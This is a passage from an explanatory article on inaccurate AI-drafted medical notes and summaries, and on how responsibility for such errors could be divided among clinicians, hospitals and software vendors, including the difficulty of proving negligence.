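The urologist apologised and corrected the letter after Green complained. She could not establish exactly how the claim got there, but thought it came from a mistake in dictation or transcription. To complete the correction, the family doctor's practice would also have to replace its copy and check whether anyone had added drug use to Green's history, because a new letter doesn't do either automatically.

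### Who should be responsible

The clinician is the obvious person to hold responsible, because she signs the note and can ask the patient whether it is true. When every document repeats the same inherited error, nobody else may be able to catch it. But reviewers miss many errors even when they try, and clinicians rarely decide how much time they have for review. HealthDay reports that Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the US health company Kaiser Permanente, complained that correcting AI notes took up time he needed for other work. He worried that managers would count on the expected time savings and book more patients. The company said it does not require clinicians to use AI.

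A hospital has more control over these conditions. It decides how long appointments last, which documents a tool can read and when to stop using it. It can also spot patterns across thousands of notes that no single doctor would see. But a hospital can't inspect or retrain a vendor's model, and a small clinic has nobody to run audits.

A vendor can fix a fault once for all its customers. Smith and Judeh hold vendors responsible for describing their products accurately, announcing new versions and reporting defects, and for how the products perform within their intended use. It seems unfair to blame a vendor for a false line that a doctor typed, but the vendor's design affects whether the tool keeps the word "possible" in a summary, shows the date of a diagnosis and looks for a later scan.

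Holding only one party responsible would give the others less reason to prevent errors. Vendors could save money on testing and rely on the doctor's signature if only clinicians were responsible, while a tired surgeon would have less reason to open the scan report if only vendors were. It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it controls. In the knee patient's case, the vendor would be responsible for the word "known", the hospital for any setting that kept scan reports out of the summary, the surgeon for saving the summary without reading it, and the emergency department for never updating its note.

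Legal liability may be harder to divide. Negligence law generally asks whether a clinician took reasonable care. If most careful surgeons would have accepted the summary, a court might find that this surgeon was not negligent, and the patient would have to bring a claim against the hospital or the vendor. He would then have to show how the error arose, which is hard without the draft, the sources and the software version.
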